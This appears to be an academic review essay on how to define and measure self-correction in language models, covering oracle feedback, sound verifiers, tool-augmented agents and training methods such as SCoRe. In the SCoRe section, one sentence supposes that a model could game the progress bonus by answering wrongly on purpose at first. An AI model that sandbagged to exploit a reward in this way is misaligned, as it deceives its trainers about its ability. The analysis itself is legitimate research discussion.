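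If experimenters follow this reasoning all the way, they can no longer measure self-correction as a separate step. With a first prompt like "write an answer, check every clause and fix any mistakes", the correction becomes part of the first answer. Experimenters also can't prove that a first prompt is the best possible, since someone may always find a better one. Huang and colleagues more practically ask experimenters to describe the task completely in the first prompt and to put equal effort into both prompts.

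### Feedback that will exist in use

Kamoi and colleagues also require that the feedback in an experiment be available in real applications. Suppose a loop retries only when an answer key shows a mistake. Without the key, the system needs another way to decide when to retry, and the experiment doesn't measure how well that would work or what resources it would need.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a rule for experiments that compare a single attempt with a retry: "The failure signal in the retry arm must be available to the deployed system." Compiler errors and unit tests that the agent can run meet this condition. Hidden benchmark answers don't, and Jarmak wants experiments that use them to guide retries to be labeled "oracle-assisted". Hidden tests may still determine the final score, provided their results don't influence the retries.

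Ray and Goyal followed this practice in a small programming experiment. The loop could run one visible test per task, and they kept the full test suite hidden for scoring. All 15 of Qwen's first programs passed the visible test, so the loop never triggered a repair, although one program failed the hidden suite. Had the loop used the hidden suite, it might have fixed that program, but the result would have been a poor guide to how well the loop works for a user who has only one test.

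Whether feedback is available can depend on who uses the system. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, had a model write regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings of text. A checking program, which they call an oracle, returned strings that the pattern wrongly matched or missed. With this feedback and up to four turns, the model solved 90% of 30 tasks. It solved 27% with generic self-correction and 23% when the feedback reported only an error.

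If the checker needs the correct pattern to find these strings, a user who has the checker doesn't need the model. If it uses examples that the user supplied, the loop is realistic, but the user could have put those examples in the first prompt. A user might also be unable to write the pattern or think of good examples in advance, but able to recognise a wrong match on seeing one. Feedback from that user would be both realistic and fair, but someone would have to review the matches.

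Kamoi and colleagues go further and say that unrealistic experiments can't be used to answer any of their three questions. They are right about those questions, but such experiments have other uses. Tao and colleagues told models whether each answer was right in order to separate finding an error from fixing it. They acknowledge that a perfect oracle is unavailable in practice and present the experiment as a diagnosis. An experiment with an answer key can show that a model fails to fix an answer even when told it is wrong, in which case better error detection wouldn't help.

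### A fair comparison is not the same as a self-made correction

Someone could accept all of these requirements and still object that they don't settle whether a correction is the model's own. They help show that the correction step caused the improvement, but not whether the model found the mistake itself.

Suppose a colleague reads the faulty median function and writes, "For lists of even length, your last line returns only the upper of the two middle values." This comment could not have been in the first prompt, because the code did not exist yet. The feedback is also realistic, since programmers often have colleagues who review their code. The loop therefore passes both tests, even though the colleague found and explained the error and the model only had to fix it.

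Kamoi et al. avoid this result by listing human feedback as oracle information, along with correct answers and feedback from stronger models. But they call a loop unrealistic when it uses information that would not be available in practice, and a colleague, unlike an answer key, may be available. The remaining reason to exclude a colleague's comment is that it came from a person, which is a reason about its source.

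In Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, Bai and colleagues had a model revise its own harmful replies. Kamoi and colleagues consider the comparison between the first and revised replies unfair because the first prompt contained no instruction to be harmless. With such an instruction, the model might have had little to correct. When it did revise a harmful reply, though, it still had to identify on its own what was wrong.

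Kamoi and colleagues' first question partly answers the objection, since it requires a fair first attempt and a correction that relies on the model's inherent capabilities. Their second question allows outside help, so a positive answer to it doesn't imply that the model found its own mistakes. One way to check whether the model did so in a loop that uses an interpreter is to run the loop again with the same prompts and number of attempts, but without showing the model the interpreter's output.

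## Third view: what matters is whether the check is reliable

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) removed parts of a self-correction loop one at a time. In most of their experiments with GPT-4, whether the model saw a detailed critique or none at all made little difference, as long as a program that never approved a wrong answer decided when to stop. They conclude that people often credit critique with gains that come from letting a model guess many times and having a reliable checker pick a correct guess. On this view, the important distinction is between sound and unsound checks, wherever the checks come from.

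A *sound* verifier never accepts a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) contrasts proof checkers, which are sound, with unit tests and language models acting as judges, which accept some wrong answers. The single test for the median function is unsound, since a function that returned 2.5 for every list would pass it. A sound verifier may still reject correct answers, and one that rejected everything would be sound. The verifiers that Stechly and colleagues used also accept every correct answer, which matters just as much.

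### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it gives each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match, using no more colours than necessary. In Blocksworld, it plans a series of moves that puts blocks into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same puzzles but renames the actions so that their names don't hint at what they do. A program can check any of these answers by doing the arithmetic, comparing the colours of connected points, or carrying out the plan step by step.

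In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 wrote an answer and then judged it in a separate query. The loop stopped if GPT-4 approved the answer. Otherwise it tried again with all its earlier answers and critiques in view, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a program judged the answer and returned the first error, every error, or only the fact that the answer was wrong. In a third version, GPT-4 got no feedback. It received just the original problem each time, up to 15 or 25 times, until the program accepted an answer.

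| Problems solved, in percent | First answer | Self-critique | Sound checker with feedback | Sound checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36–38 | 28–42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 34–38 | 40–44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60–87 | 68–72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 6–10 | 9–14 |

The ranges cover the different kinds of feedback in one column and the two numbers of attempts in the other. Extra guesses helped little without the checker. A majority vote over 15 answers solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems, 14% of the colouring problems and 42% of the Blocksworld puzzles.

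The GPT-4 scores are now out of date. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues later tested o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, on 220 colouring problems published with the GPT-4 experiment. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), they report that it solved 96% of them without an outside checker.

### Why self-critique ruined colourings but helped with blocks

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4's checking separately, on 500 colourings of which 118 were correct. It rejected 113 of the correct ones, or 95.8%. Its usual error was to invent a connection between two points of the same colour. A loop that began with a correct colouring would therefore almost always replace it, and could end on a wrong one when the rounds ran out.

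In Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans (15.5%). It caught 81% of the wrong ones, which then got another attempt.

A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows how these error rates affect a loop. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a right answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. Then

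share of accepted answers that are right = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they can't raise accuracy above this value. If the checker is sound, *f* is zero and every accepted answer is right. Otherwise, checking improves on the first answer only if *t* is larger than *f*, meaning the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

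GPT-4 failed even this condition on colourings, because it accepted 4.2% of the correct ones and 6.5% of the incorrect ones. The formula therefore predicts that checking lowers the score from 16% to 11%. For Blocksworld, where GPT-4 accepted 84.5% of correct plans and 18.6% of incorrect ones, it predicts a rise from 40% to 75%. The actual loops scored lower, at 2% and 55%, partly because some problems are much harder than others and a loop can run out of rounds. Error rates don't fully explain the result in the Game of 24, where the formula predicts a clear improvement but the score fell from 5% to 3%. Stechly and colleagues found that the written critiques contained many false claims, which may have misled the next attempt.

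A checker with a tolerable error rate on single answers can still be a poor basis for deciding when to stop revising. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an earlier version of the Blocksworld experiment, in which GPT-4 scored 40% on first answers, 55% with self-critique and 88% with a sound checker. It also compares GPT-4's verdict on each final plan with the sound checker's. GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41% of the 92 plans it approved were wrong.

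This looks far worse than the 18.6% of wrong plans that GPT-4 accepted in the separate test. The loop may account for much of the difference, because it keeps submitting plans until the checker approves one. If a checker has an independent 18.6% chance of approving each wrong plan, it has about a 95% chance of approving at least one out of 15.

Valmeekam and colleagues caution that the rise from 40% to 55% may come from the extra attempts rather than from the critique. But extra attempts help only if something picks the better ones, and the vote over 15 answers in the later experiment reached just 42%. So GPT-4's own verdicts, though poor, probably contributed to the rise.

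### How much the critique itself adds

Stechly and colleagues report very little difference between the three kinds of feedback from the sound checker. This fits graph colouring, where a bare verdict scored 38%, the first error 37% and all errors 34%. It doesn't fit Blocksworld, where a bare verdict scored 60% and the first error 87%. That gap of 27 problems in 100 is too large to put down to chance, and plain sampling reached only 72% even with 25 attempts, so the content of the feedback seems to have helped GPT-4 repair its plans. In the 2023 experiment, naming the first error also scored higher than a bare verdict (86% against 74%), though on only 50 problems.

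The claim about guessing has stronger support elsewhere. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which a model proposes partial solutions and evaluates them as it goes, had a reported success rate of 74% on the Game of 24. Stechly and colleagues estimated that the method cost about as much per problem as 150 ordinary requests. They asked GPT-4 for an answer up to 150 times per problem, checked each answer with a program, and solved 70% of the same problems.

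### Pairing a model with outside checkers

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presents a design based on this view, called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. *Hard* critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible at its point in the plan or whether a trip stays within budget. *Soft* critics judge qualities such as style, and a language model can serve as one. If any hard critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again. Only a plan that satisfies every hard critic reaches the user.

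The output is therefore as sound as the hard critics, however unreliable the model is. The model determines how many problems the system can solve, since it has to propose a correct plan at some point. People help set up the critics and clarify the problem, but Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop. Repeated prompting would take too much of people's time. It also risks the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

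*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports notable improvements from this design with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The design also helped the first reasoning models on problems that were still hard for them. On Blocksworld puzzles that need at least 20 moves, Valmeekam and colleagues raised o1-preview from about 24% to 98.2% within seven rounds, and on larger colouring problems from 64% to 94%. The smaller o1-mini improved only from about 1% to 10% on the long Blocksworld puzzles, because a checker can't help much when the model rarely proposes a correct plan.

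The guarantee is also limited because a hard critic checks a plan against a description of the world that may be wrong. The critic is sound only relative to that description. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that language models help write these descriptions and that human experts correct them. They also list unit tests among the hard critics, although a faulty program can pass its tests.

### When the model can run the check itself

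Much of the early optimism about self-critique rested on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that this applies to language models. They argued that the idea comes from the theory of computation, and that a task's difficulty in that theory shouldn't affect a system that mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training data. So they saw no reason to expect a model to check plans any better than it writes them.

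Their own group's results already contained an exception. When Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a verdict, its checking accuracy in the Game of 24 rose from 87% to 98.8%. The self-critique loop's success rate rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% reached with a sound checker and detailed feedback. GPT-4 could dependably evaluate a short sum if it wrote out the steps. On graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct answers after the same change, and the loop solved none of the problems.

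Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, replied directly to the planning results, using models from October 2024. Their critique prompt contains the rules of the puzzle and a procedure. For each action in the plan, the model looks up what has to be true before that action, checks whether it is, and writes down the state that follows. The loop stops when the model finds its plan correct or after ten rounds of critique. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the following shares of 600 Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks:

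| Who checked the plan | Solved |
|---|---|
| Nobody (first answer) | 49.8% |
| The model | 85.5% |
| The model, by majority of five checks | 89.3% |
| A sound program | 91.5% |

Most of the gain depended on the procedure. On 1,000 puzzles with up to seven blocks, the full prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. When the prompt left out the rules and the procedure and only asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully, step by step, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.5%. Bohnet and colleagues don't report accuracy when the first prompt asks for the same bookkeeping, so some of the improvement may come from writing out the states rather than checking a finished plan. Still, the model's verdicts worked almost as well as the program's on the smaller puzzles. On the larger ones, a sound program raised accuracy to 92.7%, and most of the model's errors were wrong plans that it approved.

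Boolean satisfiability gives a model an even simpler check. A formula is a list of clauses, each similar to "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the model has to choose true or false for every variable so that every clause holds. The number of possible assignments doubles with each added variable, so finding one that works can take a long search, but checking an assignment takes only one pass through the list.

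In a June 2026 study, Stav and colleagues gave five models 234 formulas that all had solutions. They then gave each model its own assignment back, with instructions to verify it and correct it if necessary.

| Model | First answer | After self-correction | Right answers made wrong, as a share of all formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.4% |
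| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 had discarded nearly every correct colouring, while these models kept nearly every correct assignment. Both tasks are hard to solve and easy to check in theory, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a model can do the checking. The models, prompts and puzzles all differ between the two experiments, so we also can't say how much of the change is due to better models.

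Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with resampling, which weakens their evidence about repair more than their evidence about checking. A fresh second attempt would probably spoil some right answers, so the very low rates in the last column suggest that the models recognised correct assignments. But a model that corrected a wrong assignment might also have done so by starting again, without learning anything from its mistake.

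Gains were smaller and less consistent where answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the five models improved by 1.2 to 7 points, and the gain was statistically significant for only two. They changed 6% to 9% of all answers from right to wrong. Two of the five lost accuracy on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, the collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

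Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy the answers to each of BBEH's 23 tasks are to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to show larger average gains, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly. This fits the idea that a reliable check drives the improvement, although the ratings come from language models.

Adding a critic does not guarantee such a check. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) let agents carry out plans in simulated worlds, where a hidden program checked every action and ended the attempt if one was impossible. Agents given a memory of their own reflections or a critic did no better than the plain agent. The agents changed the state of the world far more often than they inspected it, and most failures on solvable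 tasks came from attempting an impossible action. Bohnet and colleagues' procedure targets this kind of mistake by making the model work out the state before it judges each step.

### What is left of "external"

Kamoi and colleagues anticipated the successful cases. They expect self-correction to work on tasks with easily verified answers, such as the Game of 24 or writing a sentence that must include five given words, because the model is in the same situation as if it had a strong external tool or the correct answer. They still call such a correction intrinsic if it uses nothing outside the model.

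A supporter of the third view can also argue that if Gemini 1.5 Pro solves 89.3% of puzzles with its own checks and 91.5% with a program's, the two kinds of check are nearly interchangeable for someone who needs plans, and calling one of them external adds little. Feedback from another company's model has an external source, but if that model approves most wrong answers, its feedback is worse than a check the first model does well in its own text.

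This argument treats reliability as a matter of degree, but the Arizona State University group behind LLM-Modulo uses "soundness" to mean a guarantee. In their paper on o1, Valmeekam and colleagues write that safety-critical systems need such a guarantee and that high accuracy is not sufficient. Nobody can currently prove that a language model will never approve a wrong plan, so even the near-perfect checks on satisfiability don't meet this stricter standard. In practice, the sound checkers are then all programs outside the model, and only some of what was already called external feedback counts as sound.

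The looser standard is also hard to apply in practice, because a checker's error rate depends on the answers it sees. Iyengar found that checkers for programming tasks accept more of the wrong answers when a stronger model writes them. Asking another judge may not help, since different judges often make the same mistake. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A model that checks its own work reliably on one kind of problem may therefore need retesting on harder problems or after an upgrade.

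Even when the checker is perfect, its reliability doesn't show whether the model or the checker deserves credit for a correction. Suppose GPT-4 proposes twelve colourings in separate conversations and a program accepts the twelfth. The final answer is right, but GPT-4 was never told that the first eleven were wrong and never revised any of them. Stechly and colleagues therefore describe the model as an idea generator. Now suppose Claude Haiku 4.5 checks its assignment against a formula, finds the clause that the assignment violates and changes one variable. Both systems end with a correct answer, so a standard based only on reliability ranks them equally, although only Claude Haiku found its own mistake.

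## Fourth view: tools and training are part of the self

In the example with twelve colourings, GPT-4 found no mistakes on its own but found eleven with the checking program. Someone who always uses the two together could reasonably say that the system corrected itself. Supporters of the fourth view treat the whole system, including any tool it runs, as the "self". They count feedback as external only when it comes from a person or from a grader outside the deployed system.

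Many researchers already use the word this way. Kamoi and colleagues, whose general definition allows outside help, cite Reflexion as an example of the broad usage. Two other papers they review, *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* and *CRITIC: Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Tool-Interactive Critiquing*, have "self" in their titles even though both methods use tools to find mistakes.

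### The case for counting tools

If a person adds up a bill, checks the total on a calculator and fixes an error, she has corrected her own mistake, because she decided to check, typed in the numbers and acted on the difference. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998, arguing that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if its owner always has it to hand, can consult it easily and trusts its contents. A coding agent's command line arguably meets similar conditions.

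The way people build agents also supports a broad definition of the self. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a *harness*, the code around it that assembles prompts, calls tools and tracks progress. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts memory, tools, workflow and weights as parts of a coding agent. Researchers who remove the tools to test self-correction are testing a different system from the one people use.

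Changing the harness can also change the results, even when the model stays the same. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cite SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024. Its developers gave a model custom commands for searching, editing and testing code, and argued that the design of these commands strongly affected what the agent did. Zhu and Cai conclude that such a system's score cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

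A definition that leaves out tools would also exclude much current research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They found that almost every new system for revising text and reasoning bases its critique on something like running code, retrieval or a solver. They also found that papers on intrinsic self-correction have become rare. But they still call the signals from these tools external, and describe the change as "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability".

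The calculator comparison works best when the model itself decides to run a check. It works less well when a harness runs the tests after every edit and sends back any failures, whether or not the model suspects a mistake. Zhu and Cai count checkers and retry rules as parts of the harness, so on the fourth view an automatic check is as internal as one the model asked for. But only a check that the model chose to run is evidence that it knew when to check.

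### Stating which system is the self

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues that whether a change is *endogenous*, or produced by the system itself, depends on where the researcher draws the system's boundary. Koch writes about systems that modify their own rules or learning processes rather than their answers, but the same problem arises in self-correction. When a training algorithm adjusts a model's weights, the change comes from outside the model but from inside a system that includes both the model and the algorithm. Both descriptions are acceptable, provided the researcher says which system they mean and keeps to it.

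Koch's possible units are a model alone, an agent with its learning mechanism, and the whole pipeline, including the people involved. For self-correction, it is more useful to add the tools first and the training process afterwards. With the median function, the choice of unit has these effects:

| Source of information | Model alone | Agent with its tools | Agent with its tools and training process |
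|---|---|---|---|
| Output of code the agent ran | External | Internal | Internal |
| Answer checker used in training | External | External | Internal |
| Expected value from the user's test | External | External | External |
| Colleague's comment | External | External | External |

Once the tools count as part of the agent, the message from a failed test is therefore partly internal and partly external.

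It also matters whether something is a tool or the material a tool works on. Zhou and colleagues treat an agent's tools as part of the agent, but not its environment. If an agent runs a test that a developer wrote, the test runner is part of the agent, but the knowledge in the test came from a person. A colleague could have given the same information in a comment. A supporter of the fourth view can answer that the agent found the test through its own search, while the colleague volunteered the comment. Whether feedback is external would then depend on whether the agent sought it out, not on whether it came from a person.

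Koch also points out that widening the boundary changes what one is studying and doesn't show that the original part has gained an ability. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a faulty patch, its harness runs the tests, and the model fixes the patch after reading the failure report. The agent has corrected itself, but it doesn't follow that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can find its own mistakes, because that is a claim about the model alone.

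### Feedback received in training

Researchers also have to decide what period the boundary covers, because a model may have learned from outside feedback before it wrote the answer. For example, SCoRe, a training method that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, used an answer checker only during training. At test time the model received a fixed instruction, which began "There might be an error in the solution above", and was not told whether its answer was correct. In one example, it first gave 1 as the remainder when a product is divided by 7, then redid the last steps and got the correct answer, 3.

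Kumar and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction, because the model gets no outside feedback when it revises. Kamoi and colleagues discuss fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) under correction with external information. They mention SCoRe only briefly, as a recent development, and don't classify it.

Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of corrections. One method, STaR, used the model's own successful revisions. Another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with correct ones to make artificial revisions. They tested the resulting models on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. All figures are percentages of those problems.

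| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT, plus right answers left right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

STaR's examples contained only successful changes, so the model had no examples of when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right fixed this, but made the model trained on pairs so reluctant to change its answers that revision had no effect on its score. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*.

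The other difficulty was *distribution shift*. The examples contained mistakes that the original model had made, but fine-tuning changes which mistakes a model makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model became better at correcting the old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. A separate experiment on code suggests that a model can get better at fixing mistakes in general without getting better at fixing its own. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

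Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own current answers and receives rewards, avoids the distribution shift. But it doesn't prevent collapse, because the model can get just as much reward in training by writing its best first answer and then repeating it. SCoRe addresses the collapse in two stages.

In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. With *r*₂ as 1 for a right second answer and 0 for a wrong one, training maximises

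*r*₂ − *β* × (drift of the first answers from the original model's),

where *β* sets the size of the penalty. The model can gain little by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. Leaving out a smaller penalty for drift, the total is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ is the score for the first answer and *α* is ideally greater than 1. If *α* is 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer earns 3 points, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. A model could in principle exploit this by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. The MATH results show no sign of that, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus. The bonus did help with revision, raising the gain from 2.6 points to 4.4.

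The paper's headline gain on MATH is 15.6 points, the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points and the untrained model's loss of 11.2. Of that, 14.4 points come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so on mathematics SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The results on code are better evidence that it taught the model to fix mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, SCoRe's revisions raised Gemini 1.0 Pro from 52.4% to 64.6% and fixed 15.2% of all the programs, compared with 7.9% before training.

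Extra attempts don't seem to explain the whole gain. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers raised accuracy on MATH by 7.4 points. Splitting the 32 into 16 first answers and 16 revisions raised it by 10.5 points.

Kamoi and colleagues also require that the first answer benefit from training as much as possible. SCoRe mostly meets this requirement, because it trains one model to write both answers. But when Kumar and colleagues trained a model only to answer once, it was right 61.8% of the time, more often than SCoRe's first answers. SCoRe's final answers were right 64.4% of the time, a gain of 2.6 points over that model, or 13 problems out of 500.

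Treating everything a model learned in training as external feedback would be too strict. A model's knowledge of mathematics also comes from outside, so no correction would ever count as its own. A student who learned to check her signs from marked homework still corrects herself in the exam. Likewise, the program that graded SCoRe's training answers gave the model no feedback on the test problems. SCoRe therefore shows that a trained model can correct some answers on its own, but not that a model can learn to do so without outside help, because the training depended on the grading program.

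### Corrections within one response

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write out long working before their final answer. Their training usually rewards correct final answers to problems that a program can check. The working often contains phrases like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", which look like self-correction without a second prompt. Whether this counts as self-correction depends partly on when a model has "given" an answer. If an answer is given only when the user sees it, a change in the working is part of writing the first answer.

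In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as soon as it appeared in the working. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to find every candidate answer. More than 90% of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

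This method misses any correction a model makes before it reaches a candidate answer. If a model notices and fixes a slip in the third line of its working, it may have done what its training encouraged, but Kang and colleagues would count the result as a correct first try. Their results show that corrections after a candidate answer are rare, but they don't establish how common earlier corrections are.

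They also trained versions of two small models on reasoning cut off after one to six candidate answers. The versions trained on the longest reasoning scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points. Training on examples with more checking seems to have made the models better at solving problems but had little effect on how well they fixed their mistakes.

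D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a model's reasoning. They examined over a million responses, mostly from small models they had trained, and found such changes in about 6.3%. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of responses with a change and 32.7% of those without. The gap narrows to about 8 percentage points when attempts at the same problem are compared. A model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly, so the remaining gap doesn't show that the change does harm.

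When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked the same model to reconsider in a second prompt, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. A fresh attempt without that prompt should on average have scored the same as the first, so trying again doesn't fully explain the gain. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro call these prompted changes extrinsic because the cue comes from outside the response. Huang and colleagues would call them intrinsic because the cue is the same for every problem and contains nothing about the answer. The labels differ because d'Aliberti and Ribeiro take a single response as the unit, while Huang and colleagues take the model.

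Researchers can also plant an error in a model's working to see how the model continues. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models corrected the error in 27% of continuations without being told to look for it. In others, they silently worked around it or carried it through to a wrong answer. *FoE* (2026) reports a test in which prompts told Qwen3-8B that its working contained an error. The model was less likely to make a real correction in later solutions within a response than in the first. In the later solutions, it more often refused to change anything, or changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic.

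Training models directly to check solutions may help more. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes models that learned to judge whether their own solutions were right. When they had to continue from partly corrupted reasoning, they did significantly better than both the original models and models trained only to produce solutions. They also became better at judging other models' solutions.

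These results suggest that training on checkable answers doesn't reliably teach a model to overturn an answer it has already reached. But Kang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested mostly small ones, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current models.

### How far the boundary can stretch

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that the main obstacle for four models without special training for long reasoning was detecting an error while writing. Even when given the error's location, they solved fewer than 40% of cases. Inserting a statement of low confidence into their working steered them away from wrong paths, so the paper recommends a separate monitor that detects likely errors and prompts the model to recover.

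The paper calls that monitor external, but on the fourth view it would become part of the self as soon as somebody deployed it with the model. A critic, an answer key or even the user could become internal in the same way. If the boundary is wide enough, every correction is a self-correction, and the term no longer distinguishes one kind of correction from another.

A supporter of the fourth view can reply that the boundary should include only what will be present when the system is used. This excludes the answer key in RCI, because users don't have one, and includes an interpreter that the agent can always run. It also allows SCoRe, since the trained weights are present in use even though the grading program is not. The rule resembles Kamoi and colleagues' requirement that feedback be realistic and Jarmak's requirement that the failure signal be available to the deployed system. But they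 use availability to judge whether an experiment is informative, while the fourth view uses it to decide what belongs to the self.

The reply works less well for people. If a company has an engineer review every patch, the engineer is present in use as reliably as the interpreter. Zhu and Cai offer one reason to leave the engineer out of the self, because they separate whoever sets the task and grants authority from the model and its harness, even if that person can still approve actions or take over. This reason fits an engineer who can reject a patch, but is less convincing for one who only leaves comments.

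The rule also makes the classification depend on where someone uses the model. The same model may be part of a self-correcting system in a coding tool and have no way to run a check in a plain chat window. This is consistent as long as the researcher describes the whole configuration along with the result, but the result then applies only to that configuration. A coding agent's success at repairing programs after failed tests is little help in predicting whether the same model will notice a mistake in its summary of a contract, where it has no test to run.

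## Running code and looking things up

A tool can provide computation that the model did not do reliably, facts about the world, or facts about what the user wants. How much a coding agent loses without tests to run depends on which of these the tests provided.

A calculator contributes only computation. If a model writes that 37 × 48 is 1,766, the problem already determines the right product, 1,776, and the calculator works it out more reliably. A web search mainly contributes facts about the world that a model can't calculate, such as who won an election held after its training ended. Neither arithmetic nor an encyclopedia can determine what a user means by an ambiguous request. For example, someone who asks for the "middle value" of a list with an even number of items may want the average of the two middle items or only the upper one.

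Most feedback is a mixture:

| Feedback | Computation | Facts about the world | Facts about what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator result | Yes | No | No |
| Error trace from a crash | Yes: where and why the program stopped | Sometimes, such as a missing library | No |
| Web search | Sometimes, if a page has a worked solution | Yes | Rarely |
| Failed unit test from the user | Yes: what the program returned | No | Yes: what it should have returned |

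The entries also depend on what the request already contained. If the user asked for the median, the request already implies 2.5 for [1, 3, 2, 5], and the expected value in the test only saves the model from calculating it. If the user put the test in the first prompt, as a fair comparison would require, running it later adds only computation.

### How a tool can help without adding information

Let *x* be the task, *y* the model's answer, and *C* whether the answer is correct. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the entropy *H* measures how uncertain a reasoner with unlimited computing power would still be. If the task and the answer together fix whether the answer is correct, that reasoner can work it out, so

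*H*(*C* | *x*, *y*) = 0.

The information that some feedback *F* adds about correctness is the uncertainty it removes:

*I*(*C*; *F* | *x*, *y*) = *H*(*C* | *x*, *y*) − *H*(*C* | *x*, *y*, *F*) = 0.

An interpreter plainly helps, even though it adds no information, in Shannon's sense, about whether a program with a complete specification is correct. The program and its specification already determine the answer, so there is no uncertainty to remove. The same is true of using a calculator to check a sum.

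Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) address this kind of puzzle in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, using the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But anyone with ordinary computing resources can predict far more from the decrypted text.

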